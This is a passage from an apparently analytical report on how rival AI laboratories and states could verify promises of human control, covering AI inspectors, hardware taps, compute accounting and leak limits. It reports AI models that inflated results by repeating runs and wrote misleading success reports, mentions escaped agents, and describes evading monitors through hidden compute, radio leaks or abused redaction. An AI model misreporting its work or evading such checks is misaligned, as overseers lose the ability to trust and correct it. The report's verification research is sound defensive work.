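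*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging. On seven sets of reasoning problems, agreement among models from different families identified correct solutions better than a single model checking its own, even when the panel consisted of some of the strongest models. A second inspector could still be useful despite Kohli's result, because Kohli's panel decided by majority vote, whereas B could treat a report as clean only if neither inspector objected.

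Under that rule, and with no hidden activity, two inspectors with independent errors would raise B's confidence from 88 to 96 per cent. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the increase would be to 93 per cent. With the hidden activity described earlier, the second inspector would raise B's confidence only from 77 to 79 per cent, because both inspectors would read the same incomplete records.

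Since two models can share a blind spot, B should worry most about cases that both wrongly accept. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a method for models that check factual claims. It estimates where the models are likely to miss the same falsehoods and sends their "accept" verdicts in those areas to be checked against source material. The rivals could plant violations to find out which kinds both inspectors miss, then have a human evaluator check approved cases for those kinds of violation, using evidence such as door-badge data.

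### Questioning the rival's own AI systems

In another version of the proposal, the inspector would question A's own AI systems about who makes the decisions and rely on their honesty. An agent that prepares training runs might be able to report whether it waited for approval, whether it launched a job through a manager's account and what it left out of its summary for the approver. A might have no log of some of these things, so questioning the agent could reveal activity that an inspection of records would miss.

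An AI agent that reports on a decision may have seen very little of it. If the agent receives the message "Approved by Dana", it may be unable to tell whether Dana read the proposal, clicked without reading or was asleep while a program answered for her. It may know nothing about agents working elsewhere in the company. Many agents also start each session with no memory of the last one apart from the notes and transcripts the laboratory gives them.

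A can restrict this view further. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) notes that developers have extensive control over what their AI systems see and believe. A developer can produce versions that think another company trained them, or that do not know they are AI systems. A could divide the work so that no agent sees a whole decision, or offer the inspector a model that took no part in the work.

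A could also train a witness to hold false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model on invented documents that supported false claims. Before training, the model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Being able to spot fabricated evidence may therefore do little to protect a witness. A witness trained this way could honestly describe a careful human review that never happened.

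An admission would therefore be much stronger evidence than a reassurance. If an agent reports that it started a run without approval, A has failed to prevent it from learning or revealing this, and the inspector can look for the run. If the agent reports that a person approves everything, it may only be repeating what A told it. An admission still needs checking, because a model can be mistaken about its own past actions.

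The inspector could make the witnesses more useful by choosing them itself from the agents at work that day, questioning them separately and comparing their answers with the logs. It should also be able to question the versions that A used earlier. Forethought's draft policy would keep such versions available, because it would have developers save every model they deploy so that they could later compensate the model for any harm.

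A might also tell its systems that anyone asking about approvals is probably trying to steal secrets. The systems could then refuse to answer without being dishonest. Forethought suggests that developers reserve special markers for statements to their models that they promise are true. Only designated staff at A could use these markers with A's systems, so B could not use them to assure the systems that the inspection is genuine. The agreement should therefore require A to give this assurance.

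### How far current systems are from this standard

The argument so far assumes an honest inspector or witness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI that suggests current systems fall well short of that honesty. The group gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Neither came close, but both wrote reports implying that they had succeeded.

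Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also described the methods in detail without making clear that these had little effect and drew on existing work.

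Owen and Bye say that the reports "weren't directly untrue" but did not mention that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Such a report could satisfy the bare definition of honesty, but it lacks candour. If the models meant to give a false impression, it also breaks the ban on trying to mislead. Owen and Bye are not sure whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. B would have reason to distrust the report in any of these cases.

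This result comes from one task, in which the models were reporting on their own success. An inspector has less reason to exaggerate how well A behaved, though it might exaggerate how thoroughly it looked. The result is more worrying for witnesses, which would also be describing their own work, often for the company that trained them.

Epoch AI's researchers found the omissions because they could read the transcripts and check the results. B can't read an inspector's transcript because it would be full of A's secrets. A second model inside the sealed environment could compare the transcript with the verdict and the list of unread records, and report any mismatch to both laboratories. It might miss some of the same things as the inspector, but it could detect, without any information about A, that the inspector had claimed to read 300 approvals and opened only 40.

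## Detecting AI activity that was left out of the records

A laboratory could hand over 300 flawless approvals while running another 50 training jobs that don't appear in any log. Rinberg therefore distinguishes two things an inspection has to establish: a positive commitment, which is proof that the activity a party describes is really happening, and a negative commitment, or completeness statement, which is proof that nothing else is going on.

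Rinberg's box can provide only a positive commitment. Rinberg relies on the returning human evaluator for the negative commitment, but that person can access only the systems the laboratory admits to having. One reader of Rinberg's post suggested letting the box query the data centre directly instead of relying on files the parties submit. That would make it harder for the laboratory to withhold a known data centre's logs, but the laboratory could still conceal a second data centre.

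Within a known system, whether the records are complete depends largely on the system's design. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording each decision an AI system makes, states that a missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened, so an inspector needs a separate list of the records that should exist. *Proof of Execution* (2026) instead gives only one component the credentials to carry out actions, so every action has to pass through it and leave a trace. In the company case, that component would be the program that launches training runs, and the guarantee would cover only the machines that program controls.

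### Three omissions and their traces

A laboratory's records might leave out a second AI system running on the laboratory's own chips, work done on rented or foreign computers, or an approver's private conversation with a chatbot, and these activities leave very different evidence.

| What the records omit | Traces at the laboratory | Traces elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI system on the laboratory's own chips | Power use, network traffic, staff who run it | Chip sales, building work, satellite images |
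| Rented or foreign computing | Invoices, logins, large transfers of data | The host's bills and activity logs |
| An approver who asks a chatbot and then signs | Almost none | The approver's phone, perhaps the chatbot company's logs |

The private conversation matters most for human control. An approver who signs whatever a chatbot recommends has handed it the decision, even if every record at the laboratory is genuine. Such a conversation costs almost nothing and needs no accomplice. Most verification research concerns large amounts of computing, so it helps mainly with the other two kinds of unrecorded activity.

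### Six ways to look for undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts. An inspector has to establish that the declared work is what the owner says it is, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The last two parts are the completeness problem. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

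| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chips sign a record of what they ran | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | Small jobs fit within the measurement error |
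| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A cheat will choose whichever of the four parts has the weakest checks, so monitoring known data centres well achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding hidden data centres by tracking chips instead of buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure they stayed there, while others monitored the factories that make new ones. Chips are easier to track because few companies can make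 advanced ones, whereas a data centre can be underground or disguised, and a developer can spread one training run across many small sites. The method is weakest for chips that left the factory before anyone started counting.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast is more credible because they deliberately assume difficult conditions, including efficient training across scattered sites, but it still depends on governments paying for equipment that doesn't exist yet. They expect devices outside the AI chips to be much quicker to introduce than new features inside them, perhaps taking only months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that using the features already inside chips to prove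 to a regulator what a chip ran still needs research and development.

### MIRI's design, step by step

The most detailed plan for external devices is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It assumes two hostile states that have excellent hackers and don't trust each other's chips. Under the plan, the inspected state's AI chips sit in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.

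1. A network tap on each cable copies everything that passes and computes hashes of it. The tap is too simple to run software and doesn't know whether it is seeing a chat, a file or part of a training run.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both parties receive the same ones. The inspected party recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap isn't smuggling out secrets.
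3. The inspected party keeps the original traffic, along with a manifest stating what each stretch of it was.
4. Later, the relying party picks some hashes at random and sends this challenge through a one-way link into a guarded room at the data centre.
5. The inspected party must supply the matching traffic and everything needed to repeat the computation, such as the model's exact weights and the software versions.
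6. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each party and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation. They can also run AI inspectors that judge what the work was for.
7. If all the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both parties.

The tap records traffic whether or not the laboratory logged the job that produced it. Repeating the computation guards against false labels. If the laboratory describes the output of an unapproved job as an answer to a customer, running the customer's question through the declared model will produce a different output.

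A challenge can fail in three ways. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the inspected party has failed outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. If the computers in the guarded room give conflicting results, no verdict leaves the room, and somebody has to explain the conflict.

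This defence has gaps. A training run that spans several groups of chips requires a larger enclosure or taps on much faster internal cables. The laboratory might also send data around the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a few kilobits per second is more realistic than stopping them entirely. A limit that low would make it impractical to smuggle out a secretly trained model, but short pieces of advice could still get out. At one kilobit per second, a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years to send, while a 500-word answer of about 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds.

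Random challenges are also better at catching large violations than small ones. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If an inspector checks about 11,000 requests and all pass, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent break the rules, but that still allows up to about 4.8 million violations a day.

The design relies more on deterrence than on perfect detection. A party that wants to keep its cheating secret should refrain if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain. A reader of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong objected that this works only if an alarm means cheating. If the AI inspectors wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, 11,000 daily checks would produce 11 false alarms, and the other side might learn to dismiss a twelfth that was real. Cankaya acknowledges the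 problem and wants the parties to measure typical false alarms before deployment, but leaves them to decide how to investigate alarms.

Cankaya aims for a system that states could install in weeks or months using mostly existing components. Nobody has yet built the whole system or let a hostile team attack it.

### What 3 per cent of the chips could do

Scher and Thiergart describe another way to look for undeclared work, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets inspectors check it, and then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. How many chip-hours a violation would take depends on the rule.

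Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and, over 90 days, inspectors can explain 97 per cent of their working time. The rest is equivalent to 3,000 chips running continuously. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves at 40 per cent of its peak speed. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the unexplained chips could perform

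3,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 9.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 30 times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It is just below 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes a model poses systemic risk.

| Share of chip time explained | Unexplained chips | Operations in 90 days | Equivalent GPT-3 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
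| 97% | 3,000 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 30 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |

Under a rule that bans only training runs above 10^25 operations, 97 per cent would be just enough, provided the laboratory had no other chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could combine a small surplus at known sites with a small hidden site, so they suggest stricter limits for each.

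The company's promise covers every training run, so it leaves much less room for error. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for two hours, the 3,000 unexplained chips could run 36 unapproved experiments a day. An AI system could use those experiments to learn how to improve its successor, and a person might then approve only the final run.

The missing 3 per cent may also have an innocent explanation, because chips break, wait for data or sit idle, and power meters are imprecise. The rivals should therefore agree in advance how large a gap triggers a closer look. They will need to tighten the limit over time, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips.

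### Rented and foreign computing

A laboratory whose data centres are closely monitored could rent chips abroad. The host would know that a large computation had begun, but the host might be in a country outside the agreement, or the laboratory might pay through another company. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep most AI chips in cooperative countries, and requiring cloud hosts to report violations. A host that noticed an obvious violation and did not report it would then share the blame.

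Rivals could also require each other to list every cloud account they use and authorise the cloud providers to answer an inspector's questions. The inspector could compare the list with invoices and large transfers of data out of the laboratory. This would catch careless cheating, but not cheating through a subsidiary with its own books and staff.

Renting access to a finished model is harder to trace than renting thousands of chips, because the customer sends only text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon both sell sealed computing environments, but that their main AI model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't give customers hardware proof of which model produced an answer, so an inspector would have to rely on the host's own logs.

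### People who might talk

Staff can reveal unrecorded AI activity without any new hardware. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to the inspector, so that they could recognise false ones. Regular in-person meetings would make employees harder to silence, and the programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Inspectors would interview staff about a narrow, agreed set of subjects to protect trade secrets, and compare their answers.

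Researchers disagree about how far to rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, since they have strong precedent and can test many kinds of claim, including claims about development practices. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone, though useful alongside other checks. The disagreement is partly about how many people it takes to commit a violation.

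Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If that many people knew, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. The real chance could be lower, because managers would choose loyal people who might keep silent together.

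A laboratory that breaks its promise by letting AI systems run its research also needs fewer employees, so fewer people could report it. Baker and colleagues mention requiring AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The laboratory could train that behaviour out of its systems, but the people who did the training could then report it.

### From how much computing to who decides

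These methods can help verify a promise about who makes a decision if that decision has a large physical effect. A major training run uses thousands of chips whether or not anyone approved it. If meters and taps reveal 41 large runs and the laboratory has 40 approvals, the inspector knows that at least one run lacks a recorded approval. The inspector could also ask the laboratory to identify the approved run that produced each model it releases.

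Changes to a successor are harder to detect because an AI agent can alter one line of training code, or remove a few documents from the data, using almost no computing power. An inspector could notice such a change by comparing the files used in a training run with those a person approved, but only if it already knows about the run.

For states, Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and expect it would still be limited after five years of effort, because the devices move around and armed forces guard their details. But records of attacks may be easier to check for completeness than records of weapons. If journalists and the other side count 50 drone strikes and the state produces sealed recordings of 47, the state has to explain the other three. The count will be disputed, especially where several armies fly similar drones, and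 it can't show whether a person made a real decision in the 47 recorded strikes.

Capacity accounting is almost useless against an AI system that only gives advice. Suppose an approver at the laboratory makes 300 decisions in 90 days and secretly consults a model on each one, using 5,000 tokens each time. A server with eight chips that handles 2,000 tokens a second could do this in 12.5 minutes. That is less than two chip-hours out of the laboratory's 216 million, or about one part in 130 million.

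### The approver's private chatbot

The approver could consult an AI without using the laboratory's chips. She could spend 25 minutes with a proposal open, look at the original test results, photograph the screen with her phone and ask a chatbot whether to sign. The record would show a careful review. Baker and colleagues leave such small-scale use of AI outside their main scope. They point out that its power use could fall within the error of power sensors, and that whistleblowing and interviews are unlikely to catch it reliably because so few people need to be involved. In this case only the approver would know, so she would have to report herself.

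If she used the laboratory's own model, its servers might still hold the conversation, and the inspector could search them for text from the proposal. If she used another company's chatbot, that company would hold the evidence, and it may have no part in the agreement and good reasons to protect its users' privacy. An open-weight model on her own computer would leave no company log. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and few people would accept inspections of their home computers.

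An approver who consults a chatbot doesn't necessarily break a commitment to keep humans in control. She might use it to find weak points in a proposal, then check them herself and disagree with its recommendation, in which case she would still be making the decision. Even a complete record of her conversations might not show whether she evaluated the chatbot's advice or simply followed it.

The rivals could instead make secret reliance harder and test for its effects. Approvers could work in a room without phones, on computers that can't reach outside models. To stop them from asking a chatbot the night before, the laboratory would have to show them the proposal only in that room and give them enough time there to study it. An inspector could also ask an approver, without warning and without her notes, why she accepted one run and what would have made her refuse it. Someone who had only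 passed on a chatbot's answer would probably struggle, although she could memorise its reasons.

Planted-error tests could provide firmer evidence. The inspector could choose ten errors that popular chatbots miss but that the approver has an 80 per cent chance of catching when she works in the supervised room. If she were just as likely to catch each error at her own desk, and caught each independently, the chance of her catching two or fewer would be about 1 in 13,000. A score that low would be a reason to doubt her approvals, whether she was using a chatbot or just paying less attention. The inspector would have to keep replacing the errors as chatbots improved, and might eventually struggle to find any that people catch and chatbots miss.

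The rivals could also reduce the temptation to use AI off the record by letting approvers consult a named AI assistant that logs every exchange. An inspector could then see what the approver asked, whether she looked at other evidence, and how often she went against the advice. Some approvers would still use AI on their phones, but those who only wanted help would have less reason to hide it.

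## What the inspected party has to reveal

The records that best show whether a person made a decision are often the ones the inspected party most wants to hide. Whether the party can accept an inspection depends on what the inspector sees, what the relying party learns and what leaks by accident. In the hypothetical inspection of laboratory A, the inspector saw 300 approvals and the documents and messages behind them. Laboratory B learned five answers, the entries in the appeals ledger and the fact that A had supplied everything the plan required. Nothing leaked, under the example's assumption that the box worked.

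### What decision records contain

| Part of the record | Why the inspector needs it | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: code, data and settings of a training run | To check that the approval covers the run that took place | Research methods |
| Laboratory: test results that the approver opened | To see whether she had independent evidence | Which ideas worked and which failed |
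| Laboratory: transcripts of AI agents | To see who proposed and launched the run | Customer data, if the agents handled any |
| State: recording of the operator's screen | To see what the operator knew about the target | Targeting procedures and the quality of the sensors |
| State: times of warnings, orders and shots | To check that the order came first | Response times |
| State: codes for operators and commanders | To check that the right person gave the order | Weak points in the chain of command |

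A laboratory can remove some confidential information without harming the inspection, such as customers' names, which rarely bear on whether a manager approved a training run. The research method is harder to remove because the manager often had to judge it before approving the run. An inspector that couldn't see the method would have trouble telling whether the manager's questions were serious or staged.

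For states, the danger is often a pattern that appears only across many records. Suppose that in recordings of 200 attacks, no order comes less than 40 seconds after a target appears, and one officer handles every order after midnight. An enemy with those recordings would know how fast to move, when to attack and whom to kill first.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is the best current example of an outsider examining how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. The assessment did not cover whether people were approving the research, but checking that would require much of the same evidence.

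Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists employee surveys. METR's own description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds measurements from different stages of training and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

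This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Brinsa counts the date each model became available to most employees among the most useful facts METR obtained. Such dates would also help an inspector check Anthropic's pledge to keep a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

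METR's access proposal of 14 October 2026 asked for about 400 million input tokens (the text a model reads) a minute. If an approval and its supporting documents came to 20,000 tokens, that would be enough to read 20,000 approvals a minute. What the laboratory agreed to disclose would then limit an inspection far more than reading speed would.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

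| What METR estimated | Central figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95 per cent confidence interval) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | None given | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
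| The same growth with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Two explanations, below |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80 per cent | METR calls this a guess |

The drop to 1.4 times could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, but Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" that this might come soon. The findings rest heavily on tasks with clear answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended research, and Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum on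 its benchmarks.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so the public knows roughly where the gaps are.

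A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the basis of the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

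Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. If a laboratory did this to an inspector verifying human control, its rival would want to know at once. The agreed plan should therefore treat a withdrawn check as a refusal, and the report should name it.

### What rivals learned anyway

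Anthropic's competitors learned something even from the redacted report. A rival that believed Anthropic was pulling ahead by adding computing power faster now has good reason to look for another cause. It also knows that an outsider with access to Anthropic's plans saw no clear bottleneck ahead, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Anthropic presumably judged that these conclusions were safe to release, or that withholding them would hurt it more by reducing public trust.

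A short summary can also hide how close a case was. Brinsa compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

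An inspector that can answer only "yes" or "no" would hide the fact that a case was borderline. The rivals could add an answer for borderline cases, though it would reveal a little more. For a promise of human control, this extra answer matters most for questions of degree, such as whether the approver had enough time. Whether an approval came before a training run is rarely borderline.

Secrets can also leak from the inspector. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Using an independent inspector lets laboratories avoid giving their secrets to a competitor, but the inspector may be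 a smaller organisation that is easier to break into.

METR's later arrangement with Anthropic limits what the company can hide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's, and explained that the company cannot publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that the company may demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Rivals could copy these terms, because a list agreed in advance makes it harder for a laboratory to withhold embarrassing findings by calling them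 confidential.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that outside verdicts can be relied on so heavily. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for assessing whether an AI system might try to escape human control. People who have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement can't develop such methods together. Her argument is strong for broad questions about danger. It applies less to "Did a named person approve this run before it began?", which two inspectors with the same records should answer the same way. A promise of human control therefore suits secret inspection better than a promise to be safe, as long as the rivals write it in terms of checkable facts.

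### Transparency against security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that a similar problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the access that would reassure it may also reveal the rival's vulnerabilities, which it could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

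Suppose inspectors need to see 60 recordings of drone attacks a year to be satisfied, and the inspected government thinks 100 would expose its tactics. Any number from 60 to 99 would suit both sides. If the government thought 40 would expose its tactics, no number would work, even if both governments were keeping their promises and wanted to prove it.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground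 tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

Daley borrows another comparison from Vaynman and her colleague Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks inside may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but the same machines do both permitted and forbidden work. Decision records are closer to the fermenter. Nobody can see them from a satellite, and a single page may hold both the proof of approval and the idea the laboratory most wants to protect.

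Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help. In the drone example, it might let inspectors reach a conclusion from 30 recordings instead of 60. But if it also let an enemy work out the government's tactics from 20, no number of recordings would suit both sides. Daley expects a self-reinforcing cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival in doubt. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He adds that a government has to consider what future systems might infer from data that its rival stores today.

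Daley writes about an agreement to declare large training runs. He argues from history and doesn't measure how much information such inspections leak, and he assumes that both governments want the agreement. His reasoning still applies to promises of human control, where the inspector has to see more of the other side's work than it would to count chips.

A plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would avoid the trade-off by giving up most of the secrets. The United States and China would let each other see all their AI research, then discuss and perhaps ban whatever worried either of them. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan as roughly letting everyone see anything that any AI researcher can see. An inspector of training runs would then have little left to leak. The country that is ahead would lose much of its lead, so the plan suits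 governments that have already decided to stop racing. It has no military equivalent, because a government that showed its enemy how it chooses targets would make its forces easier to defeat.

### Structured transparency

Between full openness and a refusal to be inspected lies structured transparency, which means designing a system so that agreed information flows to agreed people and nothing else does. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes it as a way for governments to detect threats without mass surveillance, and for states to give each other assurances about their weapons. He lists several tools, each of which has a use in the company case:

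- Redaction removes details the question doesn't need, such as customers' names.
- Query filtering blocks questions outside the agreed plan, such as which training data worked best.
- Rate limiting restricts how often the relying party gets an answer.
- Pattern discovery by AI searches for signs of a violation, such as 40 approvals in ten minutes, so that no person has to browse the files.

Permissions can also be revocable, so that a laboratory could end its rival's access if the rival abused it. Drexler acknowledges difficulties with computing cost, reliability and trust.

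Redaction is the easiest of these tools to abuse. A laboratory that prepares its own files could remove an incriminating message and call it customer data. The rivals should have the box check the hash of the complete record, then remove the agreed details itself before the model reads the rest.

Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that the system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. He doesn't think it is enough for the inspector to promise to ignore what it doesn't need. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but thinks nobody has yet shown that this can be done for AI computing against a hostile state.

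### The most that verdicts can leak

A limit on the size of the verdict also limits what it can give away, whatever the inspector has read. If each report contains b bits, it can take at most 2^b different forms. A rival that receives n reports can see at most

(2^b)^n = 2^(bn)

different sequences of reports, so it can distinguish at most that many possible secrets. The reports therefore release no more than b × n bits in total. A single "yes" or "no" each week gives 52 bits a year. Sending a 100-gigabyte AI model through such a channel would take about 15 billion years.

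An answer with three possible values holds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The same arithmetic gives the limit for other kinds of report.

| Report | Most it can release each time | Most it can release in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" or "no" every week | 1 bit | 52 bits |
| Five questions with three possible answers, every quarter | 7.9 bits | 32 bits |
| Forty questions with four possible answers, once a year | 80 bits | 80 bits |
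| A free-text report of 3,000 characters, once a year | 24,000 bits | 24,000 bits |

Free text can reveal by far the most information. The third row uses the example limit and the four replies in Rowstron's system, and the last row assumes eight bits per character.

The limit holds only if it counts everything the rival can observe. If the box can release its weekly verdict at any minute within an hour, the choice of minute can reveal up to 5.9 bits, far more than the verdict itself. A box that reported after each training run would reveal how many runs the laboratory had started and when. Releasing every verdict at a fixed time prevents both leaks. The rivals should also count failed inspections, ledger entries and reports to other parties. Five competitors who each received a different bit about the same laboratory could pool them.

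Reporting less often leaks less information but delays warnings. A laboratory that sent one bit each quarter rather than each week would release at most four bits a year instead of 52, but its rival might not learn of an unapproved run until three months after it began. Daley writes of training limits that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

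### What a single bit can be worth

The formula bounds how much information the inspected party reveals, but not how valuable that information is. About 49 bits are enough to identify any square metre of the Earth's surface, so a weekly "yes" or "no" could reveal the location of a hidden command post in less than a year.

Even a single yes-or-no answer may reveal enough to harm the inspected party. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new training method works. Testing it would cost $40 million, and success would be worth $100 million. B would lose $10 million on average by testing it (0.3 × 100 − 40), so it doesn't. Now suppose an inspection reveals whether A uses the method, and B can safely assume that A uses it only if it works. B would then spend the money only if A used the method, and would gain $18 million on average (0.3 × (100 − 40)).

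Rivals can avoid this problem by banning questions about methods. It's harder to avoid when the fact being verified is itself sensitive. A government that promises human control over its drones may have to show that they cannot fire without an order. Proof of this would reassure a rival, but it would also confirm that jamming the link between operator and drone would stop the drone from firing. The rival would have suspected this from the promise, but might not have risked an attack on a suspicion. The government might therefore accept an inspection of past attacks but refuse one that covers what its weapons can do when the link fails.

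The relying party should therefore have to justify each question, and the inspected party should consider the worst use of each possible answer before signing. Counting bits can't replace that judgement, but it makes it manageable. A laboratory can think through the consequences of 243 possible reports, but not of every possible 3,000-character text.

### False alarms as messages

An honest inspector would use much less than its full capacity. If weekly verdicts are clean 95 per cent of the time, each carries about 0.29 bits on average, which adds up to about 15 bits a year. The full capacity matters if somebody uses the verdicts to send other information.

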